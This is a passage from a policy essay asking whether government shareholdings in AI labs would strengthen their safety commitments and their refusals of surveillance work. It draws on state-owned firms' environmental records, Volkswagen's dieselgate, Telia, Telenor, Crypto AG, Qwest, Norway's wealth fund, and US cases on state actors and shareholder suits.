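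The researchers got similar results when they counted government holdings above 5% of the freely traded shares, so the effect may not require a majority stake. But they found no effect for stakes held by foreign governments or sovereign wealth funds, which they think care more about financial returns. OpenAI's proposed stake would go into a fund modeled on Alaska's, so on this evidence it would do little for safety.

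Chinese studies also give reasons for caution. Kao, Fung and Li found that social responsibility work at Chinese state-owned firms appeared to serve the government's interests more than those of workers, customers or others the firms affect. *Are State-Owned Enterprises Good Citizens in Environmental Governance?* found that sulfur dioxide emissions were lower where state firms were more dominant, but the effect was significant only in some provinces.

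The American and international studies can both be right because they measured different things. Konisky and Teodoro counted violations at facilities that governments mostly ran themselves. The ratings used by Hsu and colleagues combine legal compliance with voluntary initiatives and draw partly on companies' own reports. A state-backed company could therefore earn a good rating with an ambitious environmental program while neglecting routine sampling. Politicians can take credit for such a program, while few voters notice the sampling. If AI labs followed the same pattern, state ownership would lead them to publish more safety promises but not to keep them more reliably.

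### When a contract cannot specify good work

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) makes another argument for public ownership, using prisons as its main example. A government that hires a private prison company cannot write every aspect of decent treatment into the contract. The company keeps what it saves, so it has a strong reason to cut costs in ways the contract doesn't forbid, such as hiring less experienced guards. A public manager keeps little of any savings and needs the government's approval to make changes, so they cut less but also have less reason to find better ways of working.

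On this theory, public ownership works best where hidden cost-cutting does a lot of harm and innovation matters little. A lab's safety testing fits the first condition well. Nobody can specify in advance everything a thorough test of a new model involves, and a lab that wants to release sooner can give its testers less time and still report that it ran the tests. But frontier labs depend on innovation, including in safety methods, so they fit the second condition badly.

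The argument also assumes that the government wants the quality the contract leaves out and controls how the work gets done. A 5% stake would not give it that control. In a dispute over surveillance, a ministry that did have control might see the lab's refusal as the defect and use that control to overrule it.

*A behavioral theory of Leviathan Inc* (2024) adds that state owners value stable performance more than competitiveness. A lab with such an owner might find it easier to withhold a dangerous model while a rival released one. This would help only if the government were willing to let the lab fall behind, and a government that saw AI as a race with China probably would not be.

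### Volkswagen's state directors

Volkswagen shows how little a state director may know about a company's compliance. Lower Saxony had 20% of the votes and two seats on the supervisory board. According to European Sources Online, Volkswagen still sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles from model years 2009 to 2016 in the United States with software that cheated on emissions tests.

Stephan Weil, Lower Saxony's premier, had been on the board since 2013, alongside his economics minister, Olaf Lies. In early 2017 Weil testified to the German parliamentary committee investigating the scandal. According to the transcript, the Bundestag's *Stenografisches Protokoll 25 I*, he learned of the fraud from the television news on Saturday, September 19, 2015. When Volkswagen still had not contacted him by Monday, he had someone call the company. Gardner Web reports that Volkswagen had admitted the cheating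 to US regulators on September 3, more than two weeks before Weil heard about it.

An earlier warning came in May 2014, when a research group published road tests in which some Volkswagen diesels emitted far more than the law allowed. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled about half a million cars in the United States for a software update. Weil testified that he had not known about the study or the recall. He explained that the supervisory board could demand a report on anything that came to its attention, but that its audit committee depended on managers to report suspected violations.

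According to the state government's written answer to Lower Saxony's parliament, Lies also learned of the fraud from the press, probably from a news agency report on September 18 or 19. These are the directors' own accounts, and both had good reason to deny knowing earlier. Ferdinand Piëch, Volkswagen's former chairman, reportedly told prosecutors he had informed Weil and three other board members in the spring of 2015. All four denied it, as did the two people Piëch named as his sources. Weil told the committee he knew of no written evidence for the claim.

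The board also quickly defended its managers. In September 2015 its steering committee, which included Weil, declared that chief executive Martin Winterkorn had known nothing of the manipulation, according to Landgraf in the German weekly Jungle World. *Ex-Volkswagen, Audi bosses to repay millions over dieselgate scandal* (Taylor, 2021) reports that Volkswagen's own five-year investigation later blamed Winterkorn and that the company sought to recover money from him.

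Lower Saxony had strong reasons not to look for problems at Volkswagen. Weil told the committee that the company employed more than 100,000 people in the state and that over 30% of the state's industrial jobs depended directly on the car industry. Carsten Müller, a committee member, said papers from the state parliament showed that the two ministers regularly cleared their statements with Volkswagen first. Weil said he had deliberately avoided contact with the company before the hearing. Like the government's relationship with Intel, the seat gave the state and the company access to each other.

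This evidence doesn't prove that state ownership caused the fraud. State ownership also can't easily explain the weak enforcement, since federal authorities, not Lower Saxony, approved cars for sale, and the Bundestag committee's chairman noted that other German carmakers had large gaps between test and road emissions too. The committee's draft report blamed only Volkswagen, according to Spiegel Online's account in Clean Energy Wire's *That’s how the coalition wants to whitewash the carmakers* (2017). The European Parliament's inquiry, however, found that member states had broken EU law by failing to organize efficient market surveillance, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. It also found that authorities had known of the gap between test and road emissions since 2005, according to AK Europa.

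A government director at an AI lab would depend on managers in the same way. If engineers skipped a safety test or misreported its result, the director would find out only if someone told the board. A right to question the testing staff directly, or to send in independent testers, would be more useful than a vote.

### How far the evidence applies to AI labs

A water utility breaks a rule when a sample exceeds a legal limit or when nobody takes a required sample. An AI lab usually writes its own commitment, chooses the test and judges whether the model passed. If it promises "adequate" safeguards before a release, outsiders may never agree on whether it broke the promise. There may also be no regulator to fine a lab for breaking a voluntary commitment, in which case the leniency regulators show public utilities would make no difference.

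There are also far too few labs for this kind of statistical study. To reliably detect a gap of one percentage point, like the one between public and private facilities under the Clean Air Act, a simple comparison would need about 16,000 yearly records for each type of owner. A dozen labs would take more than a thousand years to produce that many.

The international study is probably more relevant to a lab's safety commitments than the other body of evidence, because American labs face few binding safety rules and state ownership was associated with larger environmental improvements where regulation was weak. But those improvements depended partly on who was in government, and a lab's commitments need to hold after an election, even one won by a party that wants models released faster.

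The same evidence suggests that state ownership would weaken a lab's use restrictions. Hsu and colleagues found that companies did more of what governments wanted when governments owned more of them, which helps the environment when the government wants less pollution. But a lab that bans the use of its models for mass surveillance is refusing something that part of the government wants. A state owner that can get a power company to cut its emissions can use the same influence to get a lab to drop its ban.

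## Have companies with a state owner refused surveillance and weapons business?

The closest precedents for a ministry asking a partly state-owned lab to drop a ban on a harmful use are cases where governments asked partly state-owned companies to help with surveillance. Few such cases are public. Telia and Telenor, two Nordic telephone companies, both left countries where security services wanted access to their networks, and Telenor refused one demand. But those demands came from foreign governments, not the companies' state owners. The Swiss encryption firm Crypto AG helped with surveillance when its owners wanted it.

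### Telia and the security services

In 2012 Sweden owned 37% of Telia, then called TeliaSonera, and Finland owned 11%, according to *Teliasonera cooperates with oppressive regimes* by the Swedish public broadcaster SVT. Finland had owned 14% until that March, so the two states together held a majority until about four weeks before SVT aired an investigation of the company on April 18.

SVT's reporters found that Telia gave security services in several former Soviet countries direct access to its networks, which let them follow calls, texts, data and subscribers' locations. Opposition politicians, journalists and union members who used Telia told the reporters that the authorities had used this information against them. Governments often made such access a condition of Telia's contracts, according to The Local's *TeliaSonera 'profits by helping dictators spy'* (2012).

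When a state has permanent direct access to a company's network, the company never sees requests for individual people's records, so it can't question or refuse them. Anthropic is in a similar position once the Pentagon runs Claude on its own systems.

Telia's chief executive, Lars Nyberg, at first called the issue "a matter for politicians — not business leaders". A week later, the chairman met Sweden's minister for financial markets, Peter Norman, and then announced an action plan, citing "clear signals from our owners". Laurin (2012), one of SVT's reporters, gives this account in *Telco caught colluding with dictators*. Norman did not need to call a vote, because the chairman would have known that Sweden and Finland together could outvote all other shareholders at any meeting where more than 4% of the shares were not represented.

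Pressure also came from investment funds and the City of Stockholm, a large customer, which had criticized the company. Sweden had held its stake in the company throughout the period when the access was in place, but its minister stepped in only after the story reached television. Norman was also uninformed about bribery, telling SVT that spring that he knew of no corruption problem in Uzbekistan. The SEC, the US securities regulator, later found that Telia had paid an official there at least $330 million from 2007 onward.

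#### What changed after 2012

In August 2012 Telia moved decisions about major government demands from its local offices to group management, according to TeliaSonera's *Privacy and freedom of expression issues focus of shareholders meeting*. Managers in Stockholm could appeal a demand or raise it through diplomatic channels, and security services would find it harder to pressure local employees. An AI lab could similarly keep decisions about use restrictions away from the staff who work with the customer every day.

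The new process produced more disclosure than refusal. In 2015 Tajikistan's prosecutor general asked Telia's local company, Tcell, for modems with internet traffic to investigate an armed rebellion and terrorism. Tcell supplied them free, although Telia acknowledged that the law did not require this, Asia-Plus (2015) reported. Telia relied on the prosecutor's assurance that the tools would be used only to investigate illegal activity. The government had just ordered an opposition party to close and blamed it for two gun battles near the capital, according to The Diplomat's *Why is TeliaSonera Leaving the Eurasian Telecom Market?* (2015). "Illegal activity" could therefore easily include politics. An "any lawful use" clause has the same weakness wherever the customer also decides what is lawful.

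The public knows about the modems because Telia had promised to report unusual requests. Access Now, a digital rights group, had asked the company for transparency reports but thought it more important that Telia stop giving security agencies unlimited access. More than a decade later, Telia Company's *Freedom of Expression & Surveillance Privacy* (2023) still only advocates against direct government access, and it puts domestic law above the company's principles where they conflict.

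Telia announced in September 2015 that it would leave the region. Its stated reasons were mainly commercial. It could not get about $605 million out of Uzbekistan and Nepal, and it did not know who ultimately owned some of its local partners. Uzbek security services had used the network of Ucell, its Uzbek operator. In 2018 Telia sold Ucell to a committee of the Uzbek government, AKIpress reported.

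### Telenor's refusal in Myanmar

Telenor is a stronger case of refusal. Norway owns 53.97% of the company, which started operating in Myanmar in 2014. In the months before the February 2021 military coup, Myanmar's authorities secretly ordered telephone companies to install equipment that would let the army listen to calls, according to a Reuters investigation described by Euronews (2021).

Telenor concluded that it could stay in Myanmar only if it switched the equipment on. It called that unacceptable because the equipment was subject to Norwegian and international sanctions, and because Myanmar no longer had laws that protected Telenor's customers. A year after the coup, the company said it still had not switched the equipment on. It presented the refusal and the decision to sell as its own, and nobody has published evidence that the Norwegian government instructed it to do either.

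The sanctions matter here because they would have applied equally to a private Norwegian company. Telenor could tell the generals that Norwegian law forbade what they wanted, but a lab that refuses a lawful request from its own government has no such law to cite.

#### What Telenor handed over, and what it left behind

The refusal covered live interception but not customers' past call records. Norwegian police announced in September 2026 that they were investigating whether Telenor aided crimes against humanity (The Straits Times, *Norway police investigate Telenor over suspected crimes against humanity in Myanmar*, 2026). They allege that between the coup and the sale in March 2022, the Myanmar subsidiary repeatedly gave the regime historical traffic data (Teknisk Ukeblad, *Myanmar-saken*). No individual is a suspect.

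Former customers are also suing Telenor. They say it shared data on at least 1,253 phone numbers and that the parent company explicitly recommended compliance in some cases, according to the Open Society Justice Initiative's *Justice and Accountability Initiative v. Telenor ASA*. They link the disclosures to the execution of a prominent dissident. In September a Norwegian court allowed the class action for at least 130 million kroner to proceed, Digi.no's *Myanmar-saken* reports.

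Telenor replies that it had no real choice because its employees risked prison, torture or death if they disobeyed. That is a serious defense, and it would explain why a company might refuse one demand and grant another. An American lab's staff do not face such threats from the Pentagon, so a lab has less excuse for partial compliance.

Telenor argued that selling was the least harmful option because 18 million customers, along with banks and hospitals, depended on the network. It sold to M1 Group, a Lebanese investment firm. Observers expected M1 to pass 80% of the business to a company allied with the military, according to Coconuts' *Telenor denies installing internet surveillance hardware*. M1 also got the customer data. Police suspect that Telenor broke sanctions law by including surveillance equipment in the sale without the Foreign Ministry's permission.

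Telenor refused to switch the equipment on, but then sold it to a buyer who might turn it on. A lab could make the same mistake by selling its defense business to escape a demand. The buyer would get a working copy of the model but not the managers who had refused the demand.

#### What the majority owner did

Little is known about the Norwegian government's role. A parliamentary committee asked to see its discussions with Telenor about Myanmar, and the government repeatedly refused. The committee opened a formal inquiry in December 2025 and asked the national auditor to investigate in April 2026. Sylvi Listhaug, an opposition leader, wants to know whether ministers gave Telenor advice or recommendations, according to Digi.no's *Listhaug ber regjeringen svare etter Telenor-siktelse*. If a private company's owner gave such advice, investigators could demand the records, but Norwegian ministers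 have so far been able to withhold theirs from parliament.

Police searched Telenor's headquarters even though the state is an owner and would bear more than half of any damages. That counts against the worry that authorities go easy on companies the state owns, although the search came more than four years after the sale.

### Crypto AG worked for its owners

On June 12, 1970, the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss company that made encryption machines for governments. Each held half the shares until June 1994, when the CIA became sole owner, according to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*. The agencies rigged the machines so that they could easily read messages encrypted on them, AFP reported in SecurityWeek. More than 100 countries bought Crypto's equipment.

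Before the agencies bought the company, it had an informal "gentleman's agreement" with the US National Security Agency (NSA), but a new owner or chief executive could have ended it. The purchase gave the agencies control over the company's algorithms and over who ran it, so nobody inside had the authority to refuse.

Crypto's customers trusted it partly because it was Swiss, but Swiss foreign intelligence had known since 1993 who owned the company and used that knowledge to decrypt foreign communications. It did not tell the responsible minister. A Swiss parliamentary committee established this in 2020, according to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), on the intelligence blog Electrospaces. The company's shareholders had liquidated it in 2018, and their names are still secret under Liechtenstein law, according to the Daily Herald.

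The comparison with AI labs is limited because the agencies bought Crypto in order to spy, hid their ownership, and targeted foreign governments rather than their own populations. A public 5% stake in OpenAI would be very different. But a government that fully controlled a lab could order changes in how the lab trained its models, and customers would find those changes at least as hard to detect as a weakness in an encryption machine. Foreign buyers wary of a lab that the US government partly owns could cite Crypto as a precedent.

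### Qwest, a refusal without a state owner

Qwest, an American telephone company with no state owner, reportedly refused in 2001 to give the NSA records of domestic calls without a court order. According to a 2006 press report quoted by the digital rights group EFF, Qwest's lawyers asked the agency to seek approval from the special court that handles surveillance, and the agency declined. AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth all complied, according to a lawyer for Joseph Nacchio, Qwest's chief executive at the time, cited by CBS News.

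If this account is right, Nacchio refused the government, as Amodei later did at Anthropic. He relied on privacy law and was willing to cooperate if a court approved. Anthropic's refusal went further because it covered uses that might be legal.

Nacchio also claimed that the NSA punished Qwest for refusing, and this is much more doubtful. He made the claim while defending himself against insider trading charges, and a jury convicted him on 19 counts in April 2007. He believed the refusal had lost Qwest the contract for Groundbreaker, an NSA computer modernization project. He first said he had refused a request after the September 11 attacks, but the NSA had awarded that contract in July 2001. Court papers unsealed in October 2007 dated the first pressure to a meeting in February 2001, which would fit his claim. According to the press report carried by LawFuel, the claim was hard to assess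 because the papers were heavily redacted and the NSA would not comment.

Prosecutors answered that the NSA had not shut Qwest out, since Qwest was one of more than a dozen suppliers to the group that won Groundbreaker. They also relied on testimony from James Payne, who had attended the February meeting with Nacchio. The blog emptywheel (2007) objected that prosecutors wrote their filing before Nacchio made his fuller claims, so it could not have refuted them. The judge barred Nacchio from telling the jury what else happened at the meeting, according to ABC News' *Ex-Qwest CEO*, and the trial never examined whether the NSA had shut Qwest out.

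The refusal is more credible than the reprisal because the 2006 report of it relied on several people familiar with the events. The refusal is evidence that a private company can turn down its own government's surveillance request while its competitors accept. No comparable account exists for Telia, Telenor or Crypto AG.

### Norway's fund and the weapons makers

None of these companies turned down weapons work. The main evidence about weapons is a state's refusal to invest in companies that make them. Norway's sovereign wealth fund has had ethical guidelines since 2004. They bar it from investing in makers of certain weapons, including nuclear weapons, and in companies that contribute to serious violations of ethical norms.

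Under the ordinary procedure, an independent Council on Ethics investigates companies and recommends that the fund exclude a company or put it under observation. Norges Bank, the central bank that manages the fund, then decides. Exclusion means that the fund sells its shares and buys no more. This keeps Norway from profiting from the weapon but does not directly stop the company from making it.

#### Why parliament suspended the rules

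On November 4, 2025, Norway's parliament voted 85 to 17 to have the wealth fund's ethics rules reviewed, with the Labor government relying on conservative votes. Ministers feared that the rules could force the fund to sell its stakes in Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent, because of the companies' links to Israel's war in Gaza. Such companies make up a large part of the fund's portfolio. The measure let the fund keep these stakes, as Bloomberg's *Norway Suspends Wealth Fund Ethics Rules to Shield Big Tech* (2025) describes.

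Three days later, the Finance Ministry issued interim guidelines under which the council still monitors companies but no longer recommends excluding them. The council passes information to Norges Bank, which can talk to a company, vote its shares or sell them within its ordinary mandate, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Norway Pension Giant’s ‘Ethical’ Investment Policy Placed on Hold by Parliament*.

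Cecilie Hellestveit, who resigned from the council in protest, said the technology holdings had never been at risk and that parliament's decision to suspend the process "had no root in reality". Finance Minister Jens Stoltenberg, a former head of NATO, made a broader case for the government. He said it was a paradox that Norway relied on NATO's nuclear protection and was buying £10 billion of warships from the British company BAE while its fund kept such companies at a distance, according to The Irish Times' *Norway suspends $2.1tn oil fund’s ethics rules* (2025).

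In October 2026 the review committee recommended letting the fund invest in companies that make nuclear weapons for the United States, Britain and France. *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav* (Tveitdal, 2026) reports that the committee's proposal would also let economic considerations override ethical ones. Critics reacted furiously, according to *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (Norway's News in English, 2026).

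Stoltenberg's argument has some force, because a country that depends on a weapon for its defense can't easily explain why it is wrong to own shares in the maker. But under that argument, the state's interests as an ally and customer would decide what it may own as an investor. The rules lasted two decades while they mostly affected companies the fund could easily do without, and parliament suspended them when they seemed to threaten some of the fund's largest holdings.

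A fund created to hold stakes in American AI labs would have this problem from the start. Excluding OpenAI over a surveillance contract would mean selling a stake the fund was meant to own. The sale would also transfer any voting rights to buyers who might care less about surveillance.

### Whether the owner is the one asking

| Company | State's holding | Who asked | What the company did | Who decided |
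|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telia | Sweden 37%, Finland 11% in 2012 | Security services in former Soviet states | Gave direct access, tightened its reviews, later left | Management, then the board under pressure from owners |
| Telenor | Norway 54% | Myanmar's military | Refused live interception, handed over call records, sold the business | Group management |
| Crypto AG | CIA and BND 50% each, CIA alone from 1994 | Its owners | Sold weakened encryption | Its owners |
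| Qwest | None | The US government | Reportedly refused | Chief executive |

When a foreign government asks a company for surveillance, the company's state owner usually gains nothing and takes some of the blame. Swedish voters could hold a Swedish minister responsible for arrests in Uzbekistan, so the minister had good reason to put pressure on the chairman. If the owner wants the surveillance, the minister no longer has that reason, and the same private meeting with the chairman could end with the company dropping its objections.

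The three state-owned companies are too few to establish this as a rule, and only Crypto AG received the requests from its own owners. Even if half of all state-owned companies refused such requests, a company picked at random would have a 50% chance of not refusing. Crypto AG was also not typical, because its owners bought it to spy.

The way these cases became public also favors scandals. Television reporting exposed Telia, journalists exposed Crypto AG half a century after its sale, and Nacchio's trial brought out many of the details about Qwest. A company that quietly talked its government out of a request would probably leave no public trace. State-owned companies may have refused their owners, or secretly cooperated with them, more often than anyone knows.

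Telenor and Qwest also both justified their refusals by citing a law they believed forbade compliance. Neither case shows whether a company would refuse a clearly legal request from its own government. A partly state-owned lab would have to do that to refuse surveillance work if a ministry were right that the surveillance was lawful.

A US government stake would be most likely to help a lab refuse customers other than the US government. If the police of a Gulf state wanted a model to track dissidents, officials in Washington might object for their own reasons and could use export controls to support the lab, much as sanctions law helped Telenor. They might equally approve the sale to please an ally. If the Pentagon wanted the same tracking, the lab would have to refuse a government that was also its shareholder.

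## Would a partly state-owned lab keep its legal right to refuse?

Anthropic could sue the Pentagon because it was a private company whose managers wanted to. A lab with a small government shareholder would almost certainly keep the same legal rights. If the government held half the votes and chose directors, a court might treat the lab as part of the government, and the lab could then lose the free speech claim that Anthropic won in California. But the government might not need such a ruling to prevent a lawsuit, because the directors it chose would help decide whether the lab sues.

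### What protects a private lab

Anthropic won its free speech claim in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Judge Rita Lin required the company to show that its speech was protected, that the speech was a substantial motive for the government's punishment, and that the punishment would discourage an ordinary person from speaking again.

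Government lawyers argued that nothing a company says in connection with a contract negotiation can be protected speech. Lin disagreed, because the Supreme Court has held that contract talks can raise questions of great public concern. She treated what Anthropic told officials in private as protected, along with its public statements. But much of her evidence of the government's motive was officials' anger at the public statements. A lab that argued only in private meetings with its government shareholder would find it harder to prove why the government had punished it.

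EFF, which supported Anthropic in court, notes in *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) that Judge Lin did not decide whether a company's limits on the use of its technology are protected speech. If they are not, the First Amendment protects a lab's criticism of the government but may not protect its refusal to allow a use.

The government also has more freedom when it acts as an employer than when it regulates the public, and courts have extended this to its contractors. In those cases, judges use the Pickering framework, named after a 1968 case, to weigh the speaker's rights against the government's practical interests. Lin held that the framework did not apply to Anthropic because the government had gone far beyond ending a contract, and added that the government would have lost even if it had applied.

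A government that voted its shares to replace directors who had refused the Pentagon would be using a power that every voting shareholder has. No court appears to have decided whether such a vote can be unlawful retaliation. A court that considered the question would probably use the looser test that applies when the government manages contracts, since voting shares is more like that than like regulating the public.

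### When a company counts as part of the government

A state actor is a body that US law treats as part of the government, so the Constitution limits what it may do to other people. The main case on government-owned companies began when Michael Lebron, who made billboard displays about public issues, sued Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, for rejecting one because it was political. A private company may usually do that. The law that created Amtrak declared that it was not a government agency, but the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995) held, by eight votes to one, that it was part of the government for First Amendment purposes. The Court gave three conditions for treating a corporation this way:

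- The government created it by special law.
- It did so to further governmental objectives.
- It keeps permanent authority to appoint a majority of the directors.

The Court reasoned that the government could otherwise escape its constitutional duties by setting up a company. Congress's description of Amtrak still settled questions that Congress controls, such as whether the ordinary statutes on agency procedure apply to it.

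The Court returned to Amtrak in 2015, after Congress had let the railroad help write performance standards that affected freight companies. The freight companies argued that Congress could not give such power to a private business, but the justices ruled that Amtrak was not private. In their opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, they noted that the secretary of transportation held most of Amtrak's stock, and that the president appointed seven of its nine directors and could remove them at will. Congress also set Amtrak's goals, required it to run a route between Louisiana and Florida, and had given it more than $41 billion over 43 years. The justices relied on the "practical reality of federal control and supervision" rather than Congress's label for Amtrak.

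Both cases were about limits on Amtrak's own conduct, and neither decided whether Amtrak could sue the government for punishing its speech. The First Amendment generally protects private speakers from the government, not one part of the government from another, so a lab that became a state actor would probably not have a claim like Anthropic's. This is an inference, and a court might hesitate to apply it to a lab whose private shareholders never agreed to give up the company's rights.

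### Three stakes under the Lebron test

| Condition | 5% passive stake | Golden share with one director | 50% of votes, with directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Created by special law | No | No | Probably not |
| For governmental objectives | No | Only in part | Largely |
| Permanent power to appoint most directors | No | No | Arguable |
| Part of the government? | No | Very unlikely | Uncertain |

A passive 5% state stake meets none of the conditions. Founders, not Congress, created OpenAI and Anthropic, and a passive shareholder appoints no directors.

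A golden share like the one in U.S. Steel gives the president vetoes with no end date but lets him appoint only one director. A court following the 2015 ruling would look at how much the government supervised the company in practice, and U.S. Steel still has a private owner that runs and funds it. A court might treat a single decision differently, because courts sometimes hold the government responsible for a private company's act if officials compelled it. If a president vetoed a lab's attempt to leave a surveillance program, people under surveillance could argue that the government was responsible for the lab's continued work. That argument would help them sue without making the whole lab a state actor.

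The Sanders bill is the hard case. The federal commission that voted half of each lab's shares would pursue public goals, as Amtrak does. But Congress would be taking half of an existing company through a general tax rather than creating a new one by special law. With half the votes, the commission could usually expect to win board elections, but it would have no right to appoint a majority of directors. The labs would also earn their own revenue, while Amtrak has needed federal money every year.

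The president's power to remove commissioners would also matter. The bill protects them from removal without cause, whereas the president can dismiss Amtrak's directors at will. *The Shareholder President*, a law review article on the Intel stake, predicted that the Supreme Court would end similar protection for the heads of independent agencies. If the courts also struck down the bill's protection, the commission would be more like Amtrak's board, and a president could dismiss commissioners who supported a lab's refusal.

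A court that applied the three conditions strictly would probably find the lab private because Congress had not created it, but one that emphasized practical control could easily decide the opposite. The AI businesses that the bill would require companies like Google to spin off would be in a weaker position than OpenAI or Anthropic, because a federal law would have required their creation.

### What state actor status would restrain

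Becoming a state actor would also bring duties that could protect the public. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable government searches. It doesn't stop a private lab from searching its users' conversations on its own initiative and passing suspicious ones to the police, although other laws may. If the lab were part of the government, users could challenge the search under the Fourth Amendment. This protection would be valuable because people tell AI models things they would not tell an official.

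Constitutional limits on a state-owned lab would add little in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, because the Constitution already binds the Pentagon, whoever supplies its models. Anthropic was worried about surveillance that the law may permit. If the Constitution allows the Pentagon to carry out this surveillance, it would also allow a state-owned lab to help.

The free speech duties would make it hard for a state actor lab to train its model to suppress criticism of the president, since a user could sue. But the lab might also have to justify its own use restrictions in court. For example, a private lab can ban customers from using its model to run covert political propaganda and enforce that ban as it likes. If a state-owned lab enforced the same ban, a customer could argue, as Lebron did, that the government was rejecting his work because of its politics. The lab might win,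 but refusing private customers would become slower and riskier.

EFF would prefer that Congress protect privacy by statute, so that people do not have to rely on a company's willingness to refuse. A statute could bind the Pentagon and its suppliers regardless of who owned the lab, without anyone first having to decide whether the lab was part of the government.

### Who decides whether the lab sues

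Anthropic's board could have stopped the company from suing the Pentagon, or dropped the suits later. A government with half the votes in a lab could probably elect most of its directors, who could do the same, and no judge would then have to consider whether the lab had constitutional rights. If the lab withdrew a suit, it would only have to say publicly that the parties had settled.

A golden share could do the same if it gave the government a veto over lawsuits against itself. U.S. Steel's terms already cover one kind of legal action, because Nippon Steel agreed not to interfere when U.S. Steel asks the government for protection from foreign competitors. The company's general counsel, its chief lawyer, must also be a US citizen, according to the American Action Forum's *The Push Toward State-Directed Capitalism Undermines Market Competition*. A future agreement could go further and let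 the government choose that lawyer.

Shareholders who disagree with the directors can try to bypass them with a derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf and any money recovered goes to the company. Under Delaware law, the shareholder must normally ask the directors to sue first. The suit can go ahead only if the directors wrongfully refuse or the shareholder shows that the board could not decide impartially.

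If government appointees held most of a lab's board seats, a founder who still owned shares might persuade a judge that the board could not decide impartially whether to sue the government. But the same seats would be evidence that the lab was a state actor with no free speech claim to bring. The founder would have to argue that the government controlled the lab enough to bias its board but not enough to make the lab part of the government. A judge could accept both arguments because the legal tests are different, though no court appears to have faced that combination.

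### What directors and controlling owners owe

Directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, even if a government appointed them. A director who dropped a strong legal claim worth billions of dollars just because the Pentagon asked would breach those duties. Other shareholders would struggle to prove the breach, because the director could say that suing a major customer was bad for business, and courts rarely second-guess such judgments.

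Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a public purpose. Delaware law requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against that purpose and the interests of the people the company's conduct affects. This gives them more legal room to turn down a profitable surveillance contract, or to pay for a lawsuit defending the refusal. Directors of an ordinary company would have to justify the same refusal as good for shareholders in the long run.

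The rule permits a refusal but does not require one. Directors meet the standard if their decision is informed and disinterested and a person of sound judgment could approve it. Only shareholders, rather than the people under surveillance, can sue to enforce the balance. Those suing must together own at least 2% of the stock or, if the company is listed, $2 million worth if that is less. A government with 5% would qualify, so it could sue the directors of a lab that refused it and argue that they had given too little weight to profit.

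Delaware law places an extra duty on controlling shareholders not to use their control to enrich themselves at the other owners' expense, but this duty protects the other owners' financial interests and doesn't cover a lab's use restrictions. If a government that controlled a lab made it sell surveillance tools to the Pentagon at half price, the other shareholders could object because the government would be on both sides of the deal. If the Pentagon paid full price, they would have little to object to, however harmful the surveillance was.

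A shareholder with more than half the votes has control. Under a 2025 amendment to Delaware's corporate law, a shareholder with less than a third of the votes has control only if it has the right to choose most of the board. The government would therefore not owe the other shareholders a controlling shareholder's fiduciary duty if it held a 5% stake, or a golden share that let it choose one director. It probably would owe them that duty if it held half the votes and had real power over management.

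### What the AIG suit shows

The best test of what shareholders can do about a government takeover came from the 2008 rescue of the insurer AIG. *Starr International Company, Inc. v. United States* (2017), a decision of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, recounts the events. On September 12, 2008, AIG told the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that it urgently needed $13 billion to $18 billion. Within days the figure passed $75 billion. On September 16 the Federal Reserve offered an $85 billion loan, on condition that the government receive 79.9% of the company. The Treasury secretary had also told AIG's chief executive that he would lose his job. All but one of the directors thought the terms better than bankruptcy, and the board accepted.

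Starr, a large AIG shareholder run by AIG's former chief executive Maurice Greenberg, sued the government in 2011. It argued that the Federal Reserve could not demand shares in return for a loan under the law governing its lending. The trial judge agreed that the government had acted illegally but awarded no damages, because the shares would have been worthless without the loan.

The appeals court threw out even that finding. It held that when a company issues new shares, the harm falls on the company and dilutes every shareholder equally, so the claim belonged to AIG. AIG's directors had already declined to sue, and the court said that AIG "has exercised its business judgment" (quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *US court*). The government's stake does not obviously explain the directors' decision, since the government had sold its last AIG shares by December 2012, before a judge dismissed the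 derivative claims in 2013. The directors may also have been influenced by the fact that AIG had survived because of the loan.

An OpenAI investor who objected to giving the government 5% of the company would face the same obstacle, because the claim would normally belong to OpenAI, whose board would have approved the gift. Richard Paisner's lawsuit over the Intel stake is also derivative, meaning he is suing on the company's behalf, so he too has to overcome the board's control over the claim while challenging the board's own decision.

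Starr tried to avoid this rule by arguing that the government had controlled AIG from the day it offered the loan. The trial judge had found a "complete mismatch of negotiating leverage". The appeals court assumed this was true but held that control requires a majority of votes or actual direction of the company's business, not just leverage. By that standard, a threatening phone call like the one Intel received from the Commerce Department would not give the government a controlling shareholder's duties.

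#### How a routine vote helped the government

AIG's ordinary shareholders also had a vote that might have limited the government's power, but it did not protect them. For the government to convert its preferred stock into 79.9% of the ordinary shares, AIG would have needed to issue roughly 12 billion more. It had already issued about 3 billion of the 5 billion its charter allowed, which left room for only 2 billion. In June 2009 the ordinary shareholders voted down an increase in the limit.

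At the same meeting, shareholders approved a reverse stock split that turned every 20 issued shares into one. This cut the issued shares to about 150 million but left the limit at 5 billion, which made room for the roughly 600 million new shares the government then needed. Starr, which had voted for the split, called it a trick to get around the ordinary shareholders. The courts rejected that claim because the split's main purpose was to keep AIG on the New York Stock Exchange, which required a share price of at least $1.

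A lab could lose a protection in the same way. If its founders could veto new shares but not stock splits, a routine vote might make their veto useless.

#### Whether a government owner has a shareholder's duties

Starr's parallel suit accused the Federal Reserve Bank of New York of breaching duties to AIG under Delaware law. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit rejected the suit in *Starr International Co., Inc. v. Federal Reserve Bank of New York* (2014). Delaware law requires a controlling shareholder to protect the company's interests, but the bank had a federal duty to protect the national economy, and the judges held that the federal duty displaced the state one. The Supreme Court declined to hear Greenberg's appeal in June 2014, Carrier Management (2014) reported.

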